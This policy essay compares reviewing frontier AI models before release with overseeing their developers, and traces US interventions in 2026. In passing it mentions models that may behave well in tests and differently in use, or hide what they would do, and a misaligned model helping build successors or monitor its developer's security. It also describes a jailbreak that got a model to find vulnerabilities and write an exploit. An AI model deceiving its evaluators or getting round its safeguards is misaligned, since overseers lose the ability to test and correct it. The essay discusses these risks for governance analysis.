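# Reviewing frontier AI models one release at a time or overseeing the companies that build them, and the problem of secrecy in both

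## What can be regulated, and what can be kept secret

Frontier AI regulation is the rules and arrangements through which governments try to prevent serious harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. It takes two main forms. In a release review, a government examines one model before its developer, the company that trained it, makes it available to others. In developer oversight, which the literature calls entity-based regulation, a government supervises the company's conduct as a whole, including how it tests its models, guards them against theft, and handles models that nobody outside has seen. One law can contain both. Both forms require the government to rely on knowledge held by a few companies, and leave everyone else dependent on what the government chooses to disclose about its decisions.

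*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, reserves the word "frontier" for the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can support many different applications. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of early workshops on the subject, noticed that people use "frontier" in two ways. Some mean models at the cutting edge. Others mean any model above a certain level of risk, a category that keeps growing because a model can fall far behind the cutting edge and still be as dangerous as before. Toner and Fist thought the first meaning was a more workable basis for regulation.

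Lawmakers have mostly chosen longer phrases. The Biden administration used "dual-use foundation models" in an executive order that President Trump later rescinded, and the European Union uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in its AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that these terms are not synonyms. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, warns that the legal definitions may diverge further as each jurisdiction updates its own.

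### From training to release, and after

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, using writing from nearly the whole internet. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by showing it good answers or rewarding it when it solves a problem. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report that pretraining once took roughly 99 percent of the computing power. By 2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to rise. Post-training also accounts for more of what a model can do than it once did.

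Before releasing a model, and often while training it, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. It may also let outside firms or government institutes run their own. These tests vary widely in how much they reveal. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time and access outside testers had, and whether the developer paid them or limited what they could disclose. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, developers concede that many of their evaluations are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task and that the results change with the software around the model.

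A developer can use a model inside the company months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses an unreleased model to make money on the financial markets. In a more troubling case they describe, a model whose aims diverge from its developer's intentions helps build the next models or monitors the company's own cybersecurity. In either case, the company's customers might not know that the model exists.

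Release means making the model available outside the developer, to selected customers or to everyone. Access to older models varied widely. Google kept its Gopher model entirely closed. OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an API, which let customers send requests to a model that stayed on the company's computers. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.3, the numbers set during training, so that anyone could download the model and run it. Once copies of an open-weight model have spread, the developer cannot recall them. A release can also come in stages, so "before release" can refer to more than one date. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to assess the model, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had separate tiers of access for cybersecurity researchers.

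The model's capabilities can also change afterwards. Its developer, or a customer with sufficient access, can fine-tune it by training it further on narrower material. Engineers can scaffold it with software that gives it tools and lets it carry out long tasks, perhaps alongside dozens of other models. Many models also do better when given more computing time to answer. RUSI cites a case from late 2025 in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group took a commercially available model, added its own scaffolding, and automated most of an operation against about thirty targets.

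All this makes it hard to say when a changed model has become a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think requiring full disclosures after every minor adjustment would make little sense, but they doubt that lawmakers can write a general definition of the adjustments that matter.

### The harms, and two government testers

Most of the interest in regulating frontier models comes from concern about three kinds of harm. A model might carry out cyberattacks or help people do so. It might give someone the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Or its developer might lose control of it, because the model deceives the people overseeing it or acts on its own in ways they did not intend and cannot easily stop. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

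Evidence about AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks has changed quickly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on the hardest simulated company network that the British government institute had built. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026. However, the test had no active defenders, and the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Those safeguards might not restrain a thief who had copied the model, or the developer's own staff.

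The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with a budget of £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, and its research covers loss of control as well as misuse.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for risks to national security. By October 2026 the center had been renamed, and its page on the NIST website was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*; earlier documents use the old name. NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the center's focus, but not loss of control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move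 to White House* (2026) reports that the center also has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Trigger and duty

Any rule about frontier AI has to set a trigger and a duty. The trigger is the test that decides whether a model or a company falls under the rule, and the duty is what the rule then requires. Bommasani and colleagues combine the two when they ask which entities must comply with which obligations.

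Older laws show the difference between regulating a product and regulating a firm. American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, a rule that the product itself triggers and must meet. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, whatever they sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute this difference to how risk arises in each industry. A medicine usually does not become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is closer to banking. People can easily alter models after release, which supports their view, though an open-weight model seems more like the medicine once its developer has released it.

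However, what triggers a rule need not be what the rule regulates. A rule can put a whole company under supervision because of a model it built, or require each of a company's models to be examined because of the company's size. Four hypothetical rules show the possible combinations.

| | Duty concerns the model | Duty concerns the company |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger concerns the model | A model that passes a set hacking test must undergo a government examination before release. | A company that has trained one such model must vet all staff who can reach its research secrets. |
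| Trigger concerns the company | A company that spends over $2 billion a year on AI research must submit every new model for examination, however small. | A company that spends over $2 billion a year on AI research must appoint a chief risk officer and report twice a year on its internal use of models. |

A rule whose trigger and duty both concern the model is release review in its plainest form, and a rule whose trigger and duty both concern the company is developer oversight in its plainest form. The mixed rules deserve attention because people often object to one half of a rule as though they had refuted the other. One complaint is that a trigger based on training compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model, will miss small models with dangerous abilities. A legislature could answer this by choosing a different trigger and still requiring the same examination of models. The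 complaint that examining models does nothing to stop a foreign spy from stealing a developer's research is about the duty, so changing the trigger would not answer it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want characteristics of the company to trigger regulation, and they think the duties should often cover the company's procedures too. But they acknowledge that a statute could cover any developer that has trained at least one sufficiently large model and then impose duties across the whole company. Such a law would reach staff vetting and internal governance, which a review of the model alone would not. It would still have the weaknesses of a trigger tied to models, but they regard it as a sensible intermediate step.

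Ball and Ramakrishnan also claim that starting from the company removes the problem of deciding what counts as a new model. This is true only if the company's duties don't depend on that decision. The invented company that must submit "every new model" still has to decide which of its models are new, and its spending doesn't help it decide. The problem does go away under the duty they themselves suggest, which requires a company to disclose at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and to report big decisions in between.

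The choice of trigger also determines how early a duty can begin. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts but learns a model's test results only after development, and that the model's effect on the world can be measured only after release. A government that wants to influence how developers train their models therefore cannot rely on a trigger based on the number of users.

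### Five things to disclose, and four audiences

Suppose a government tells a developer to hold back a model for two months. It could be open or secret about five different things:

- the rules, including the threshold that brought the model under review;
- who takes part, meaning the developers that submit models and the agencies and outside experts that examine them;
- the findings, or what the model did in the tests;
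- the reasons for the decision;
- the means of challenging it, such as a right of appeal and a deadline for using it.

Findings are easy to confuse with the reasons for a decision. Knowing that a model can break into a company network is not enough to understand why officials chose a two-month delay over a stronger safeguard or no action. Two officials given the same finding might choose differently.

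Each of the five can be open to some people and closed to others, and four audiences matter most. The regulated company must know the rules to follow them, and the reasons to fix what officials object to. The legislature needs enough of the findings to judge whether the law works and whether the agency has enough money and staff. Courts need the rules and the reasons to decide whether officials stayed within their powers. The public, including journalists and independent researchers, has the weakest claim to technical detail, but it bears the risk if the review goes wrong.

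Information shared with one audience is not necessarily shared with others. The Commerce Department named Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI when it announced agreements for CAISI to test their models before deployment, so the public knew who was taking part. But ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing.

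There are good reasons to tell some audiences more than others. Toner and Fist proposed that developers report securely to a regulator, which would decide what to pass on. They argued that full publication could give away valuable designs or show attackers how a company protects itself. Bommasani and colleagues also see little risk in giving commercially sensitive information to a government that can keep it safe. They would disclose a specific vulnerability first to the people who can fix it, but they say general facts about a model's risks can usually be made public without harming security.

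A government can also keep a test secret and publish the rule that calls for it. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, which RUSI cites, publicly give the European Commission's AI Office the power to request information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, with independent experts if it wishes. If the Office wanted to test a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, it would have good reason to keep the questions secret, because publishing them might teach an attacker something and a developer could train its model to do well on them. Citizens could still check that the Office had the power to run the test. RUSI contrasts the EU's public rules with the American arrangement under Executive Order 14409, where the government uses a classified threshold to decide which models it previews, so outsiders cannot work out whether a given model qualifies.

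## What reviewing a model before release involves

A threshold, whether classified or public, determines only which models the government examines. The examination's possible effect depends on what officials are allowed to do with the results, and release reviews fall into four levels of strength on that basis.

Under voluntary testing, a developer chooses whether to let officials examine a model, and it can release the model whatever they find. Compulsory notification requires the developer to give the government information, such as the results of its own safety tests, but not to ask permission. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the Biden administration's executive order as an example. If officials have a power to block, the developer can go ahead unless they object in time, whereas compulsory approval makes it wait until they agree.

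| | Must the developer take part? | Can officials stop the release? | What if officials miss the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | No | No | The developer may release |
| Compulsory notification | Yes | No | The developer may release |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by objecting | The developer may release |
| Compulsory approval | Yes | Yes, by withholding consent | The developer must wait |

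Giving an agency the power to block releases looks much the same as requiring its approval for each one, if the agency works quickly. But an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through if it could only block releases, and would delay harmless ones if every model needed its approval. In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) something close to a power to block. Companies had to send it evidence that a new drug was safe, and it had only 60 days to refuse.

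CAISI's agreements with developers are the mildest form of review. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, the center reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently give the center versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. But the center also evaluates models after release, and NIST did not say how many of these evaluations took place before release, or how often a developer changed or delayed a model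 as a result. The center could not have forced a developer to do either, because the law that established NIST lets it set standards but not enforce them, as *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains.

### The steps of a review

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a detailed compulsory approval scheme that borrows from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Its hypothetical regulator gets involved before training begins, but the regulator's later work shows what any release review has to settle.

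The rule must specify who applies the trigger and when. In Salvador's scheme, the developer reports how much computing it plans to use. Anything above 10²⁶ operations needs approval, and officials can also review a smaller model if its design is unfamiliar. The rule must also specify which stage of a release it applies to. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that developers often try a model out on paid testers before offering it widely.

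Officials then need access to the model, and the rule has to specify which version they get and for how long. They may need a version with its safeguards off, as in the British institute's network test, and another with them on, to see whether the safeguards hold. Salvador also wants the regulator to have the weights, so that it can repeat any experiment the developer can run. The regulator would have to protect its copy from theft. It would also have to check that the developer releases the same model it submitted, which Salvador considers a significant challenge.

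Before testing starts, officials and the developer should both know what the tests are supposed to establish. Salvador has officials list the requirements in one document and the developer propose experiments in another to show that the model meets each requirement. The developer then runs the experiments, trying to draw out the model's worst behaviour, and uses the results to argue that the model meets the requirements. Officials repeat a sample of the experiments, ideally without telling the developer which ones, and may add private tests.

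Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable before the results can be used to decide whether to release a model. Salvador gives the release decision to a board of officials, inspectors and independent machine-learning experts. The board checks each requirement and then considers the model as a whole, because a list of very specific requirements can miss something important and still make the model seem safe. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that instead of approving or rejecting a model outright, regulators could tell the developer to run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further.

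An approval can carry conditions, such as limits on who may use the model, security standards for the data centres that run it, and a procedure for shutting it down in an emergency. Somebody has to check that the developer meets them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a discouraging example from medicine, a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

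A review deadline needs a starting point, usually the day the developer submits a complete application, and a rule for what happens when officials miss it. Officials also need a way to pause the deadline while they wait for answers, or a developer could use up the review time by responding slowly. FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a new drug, and a frontier model might be out of date after a review that long.

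An appeal requires an independent body to hear it, written reasons for the original decision, and a rule on whether the model stays off the market in the meantime. It also has to be quick, because the model may be obsolete after a year. A developer cannot contest a test result it has not seen, so appeals are harder when officials test in secret.

Finally, the rule must specify which later changes require another review. Salvador would have developers notify the regulator before they fine-tune a model to fix a safety problem. The model would generally stay in use while officials repeated some of the tests. Officials would also re-examine it periodically with the latest scaffolding, and could suspend or revoke the approval. Revoking approval of an open-weight model would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

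### Drugs and aircraft

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro reports the remark and rejects the comparison with drugs.

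A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and that it works. It tests the drug on animals and then on people, in several rounds of trials. The burden of proof is on the company, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies take testing seriously because the FDA can veto the drug. The company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. It also has reason to behave well, since it will need the FDA's approval for other drugs. Both incentives would apply to an AI developer that expected to release a new model every few months.

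AI models differ from drugs in other ways too. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas developers and customers keep altering models. Drug reviewers also know roughly what to look for, such as liver damage, which researchers can define, count across thousands of patients and assign a probability. Nobody has statistics like that on AI models helping people to start epidemics. Testers can attack a model to find its faults, which is called red-teaming, but they mostly find the kinds of fault they thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. It is also unclear what would correspond to proving that a drug works. A general-purpose model has many uses rather than one disease to treat, so officials would struggle to weigh its benefits against its dangers.

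Carpenter and Ezell consider the two greatest obstacles to approval of frontier AI to be the lack of well-defined, measurable risks and the difficulty of enforcement, but they don't conclude that approval is impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale, and took most of a century to reach its present form as pharmacology and statistics improved.

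Aircraft certification handles novelty better. The manufacturer must show that its design meets every item on a list drawn from federal regulations, some of them very precise. Emergency lights, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. When a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions, as it did 32 times for the Airbus A380. The burden of proof is again on the manufacturer, although the FAA also sends its own pilots to check the flight tests. Salvador likes this approach because a new airliner, like a frontier model, starts as a design and goes through an expensive build to become a prototype that people can test.

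But aeronautical engineers can say what a safe aircraft must withstand. Salvador does not attempt an equivalent list for AI, and considers writing one and finding experiments that reliably prove each item to be among the scheme's main challenges. Aircraft also perform the same whether or not an inspector is on board, whereas Carpenter and Ezell mention a concern that training might lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use.

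### The case for approval

The argument for compulsory approval doesn't depend on either comparison. It has six premises:

1. Some frontier models could cause harm too severe or widespread for anyone to put right afterwards.
2. Developers will sometimes release such models anyway, because they gain from being early while other people bear most of the harm.
3. Tests before release can identify enough of the dangerous models.
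4. Officials can judge those tests and enforce a refusal.
5. Weaker measures, such as voluntary testing or lawsuits after the event, would prevent less of the harm.
6. The harm that approval prevents outweighs the cost of delaying or losing useful models.

Salvador supports the first premise with a precedent. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the 1938 drug law in response, and Salvador wants Congress to act on AI before a comparable disaster. People disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

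Some direct evidence for the second premise comes from a *Washington Post* report, cited by Salvador, that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date. But a developer would also suffer from a catastrophe blamed on its model, so the premise probably holds for some releases and not others.

The premise about testing is the weakest, for the reasons Carpenter and Ezell give. It is more plausible for cyberattacks, where testers can watch a model try to break into a network, than for loss of control, where a sufficiently capable model might hide what it would do.

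Castro points out that the major developers have generally not objected to government testing, a weaker measure than approval, and that most already took part voluntarily. If that continues, compulsory testing would add little for them. Approval would matter for a developer that refused to take part, or that saw alarming results and wanted to release the model anyway. The case for approval therefore depends on how often developers would do either.

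### Delay, expertise and foreign competition

Critics of approval mostly dispute the premises that officials are competent to judge models and that the harm from delay is acceptable. Castro notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft's safety, while developers often produce new AI models within months. Waiting for permission would discourage developers from experimenting.

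Salvador would reduce the wait by having officials plan the tests while the model is still training and check each result as it arrives. Few models would need review, because few would cross the threshold. In 2024, Belfield similarly expected only a handful of companies to train frontier models, each only once or twice a year. But OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 to GPT-6.2 before the end of the year, so a regulator would have to work faster than Salvador or Belfield assumed, or review some updates only lightly.

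Changing the rules could take longer than reviewing a model. Mark and Scher write that, under the usual American procedure for a significant regulation, the White House budget office takes up to 90 days to review the draft, the public gets 30 to 60 days and sometimes 180 to comment, and a second review takes up to 90 days. Getting permission to collect information from companies can take about 200 more days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this. The exemption would make the agency quicker but remove the period in which outsiders can read and criticise a rule before it takes effect.

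Another objection is that developers understand their models better than anyone, and governments have few people who know enough to challenge them. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and no similar workforce exists for AI.

One reply is to license outside experts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two federal proposals under which the Commerce Department or CAISI would license independent bodies to assess frontier models. However, many of the bills on such bodies acknowledge that no settled standards exist for judging either AI systems or the assessors. A simpler answer is for a government to pay to build the expertise itself, which the British institute's tests suggest is possible. Castro, who opposes approval, also wants Congress to give CAISI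 more money.

The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Castro argues that other countries will keep producing frontier models and that Americans will be able to download the open-weight ones. Requiring approval before release would then burden American companies without keeping dangerous capabilities from determined criminals.

Foreign rules might converge on American ones. European countries long regulated drugs more lightly than the United States did, but Carpenter and Ezell report that they moved towards the American approach and that many observers now consider them stricter. Belfield proposes to speed up convergence on AI by denying advanced chips to countries without an internationally certified system of regulation. An international agreement of this kind could take years or decades to build. Until then, holding back an American model would help only until foreign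 developers caught up. Even a few months could be valuable if software companies used them to fix the weaknesses the model had found, but the delay would help much less against a danger with no quick remedy.

### Political misuse and the Constitution

A government that can refuse permission to release a model can use that power against companies it dislikes. Castro asks readers to imagine the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War if officials could easily have held up every commercial release of the company's frontier models. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects an "FDA for AI" to punish companies that are out of political favour.

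Londoño also provides much of the reply, which is that Congress could require a regulator to publish its reasons, hear criticism and allow appeals, and could limit what the regulator may do to a model. Londoño still considers FDA-style approval undesirable, but thinks the administration's informal and nominally voluntary process of summer 2026 was worse because it had few of these protections. So avoiding a formal approval system does not keep politics out. But formal protections also have limits, because a developer that will soon need permission for its next model has reason to avoid suing the regulator, as well as reason to be honest with it.

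The constitutional objection to requiring approval before release begins with free speech. Castro regards AI models as closer to publishing than to medicine, and American law has long disfavored requiring permission before publication. Mark and Scher think an approval requirement could survive a challenge. They read the First Amendment as probably protecting the algorithms that people write to train models and the text that people use models to produce, but probably not the weights, which instruct a machine and do not communicate ideas between people. The Supreme Court has not decided these questions, so Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection.

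The legal standard would then depend largely on what the tests were for. Rules that ignore the subject of speech need only be substantially related to an important government interest. A test for instructions on making biological weapons might count as a rule about content, which would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher believe the government could meet this stricter standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They think the argument would work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges might find too speculative.

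When officials license speech, courts generally also expect clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and they expect the government to justify any refusal. This last requirement is hard to reconcile with drug and aircraft approval, where the applicant has to prove its case. A statute could require the developer to supply the evidence and the agency to defend any refusal in court. But that system would be weaker than the FDA's, because doubt would count less clearly against the applicant.

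The president probably could not create an approval system alone. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher find no agency with such authority over frontier models. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act for its order, but Mark and Scher read that law as a way to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict what companies release. Congress could grant the authority by passing a statute that also set the standards, the deadline and the right of appeal. It had not done so by the summer of 2026, when the administration intervened in the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

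## The American release reviews of 2026

The first of these interventions followed from a model that Anthropic had decided not to sell to the public. On 7 April 2026 the company gave a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model, to help them defend critical computer systems. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the model to make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Also on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

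The Trump administration had rescinded Biden's notification requirement on its first day in office, but the alarm changed its position. By early May 2026 White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to examine new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it.

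Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The draft let developers choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would become a licensing system. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

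Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that 90 days was a real drawback. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who had observed that developers recently released six models in three months, and they doubted that CAISI had the staff to keep up. But they thought the drawback was worth accepting. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would have to improvise under political pressure when a dangerous model appeared.

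### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony on 2 June, with the 90 days reduced to 30. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 covers release review.

Section 3(a) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Because the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had no unusual hacking ability would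 not meet it.

Section 3(b) told the same agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, the organisations that may use the model before the public can.

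The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, not when the public does, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and its partners two weeks after that, the model would have to be ready for inspection about six weeks before public launch.

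Section 3 gives officials no way to act on what they find, so on paper the scheme is only voluntary testing. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On the day of the signing, the White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Two of the order's general provisions weaken that reassurance. The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that believed officials were running a licensing system despite the disclaimer would have to find another law to sue under.

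### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order and long before the framework existed, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, and only for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block answers that might help an attacker.

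Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the American government, the British institute, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in voluntary testing before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak, which they used to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

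At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

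The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and the two sides described the danger very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to turn the model into a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were the last resort. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find.

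Anthropic later published evidence for its version in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The paper reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and removing Fable 5 from the market protected nobody from it. But Anthropic had a stake in the results, since it ran the tests during a dispute over its own product.

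The government offered less to check. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler, when pressed, said such assessments were CAISI's job. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its original and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These statements are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a gap. But there was no agreed measure of how serious a gap must be before a government should act.

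Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a system for scoring jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.

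The government restored access to the models in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The exemption covered their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could choose who used it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

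Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff, computing power and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. DW reports that Lutnick presented the lifting of the controls as a response to such commitments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, wording that leaves room for a different judgement later.

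The episode is awkward for supporters of testing before release. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards, but an outside company still found a way around them, and the government acted three days after launch. Either the earlier review had missed a serious jailbreak, or the government had no good standard for telling a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

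Before Anthropic's review had ended, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model only to customers the government had cleared. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback.

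The strongest version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the beginnings of ways to attack the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working attack, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the most dangerous level in its safety framework. The government evidently wanted more caution than that rating alone required. OpenAI's launch announcement called the limited preview a short-term step and objected to making it the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

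On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time, but declined to publish the text. Officials described it to selected companies the next day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on those meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review of up to 30 days, the models would sit in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

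Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they meant to release. This makes the government more likely to test what customers will use. It also means officials see the model when training is nearly over, so their findings are more likely to lead to extra safeguards or a delay than to changes in how the developer built it.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, and explicitly does not restrict them once they are public. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies the administration was considering a change. Even with that change, a voluntary scheme would have little influence over the strongest Chinese open models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework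 means for China*, 2026). Another source said that the scheme depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which matters far less to a company in Beijing.

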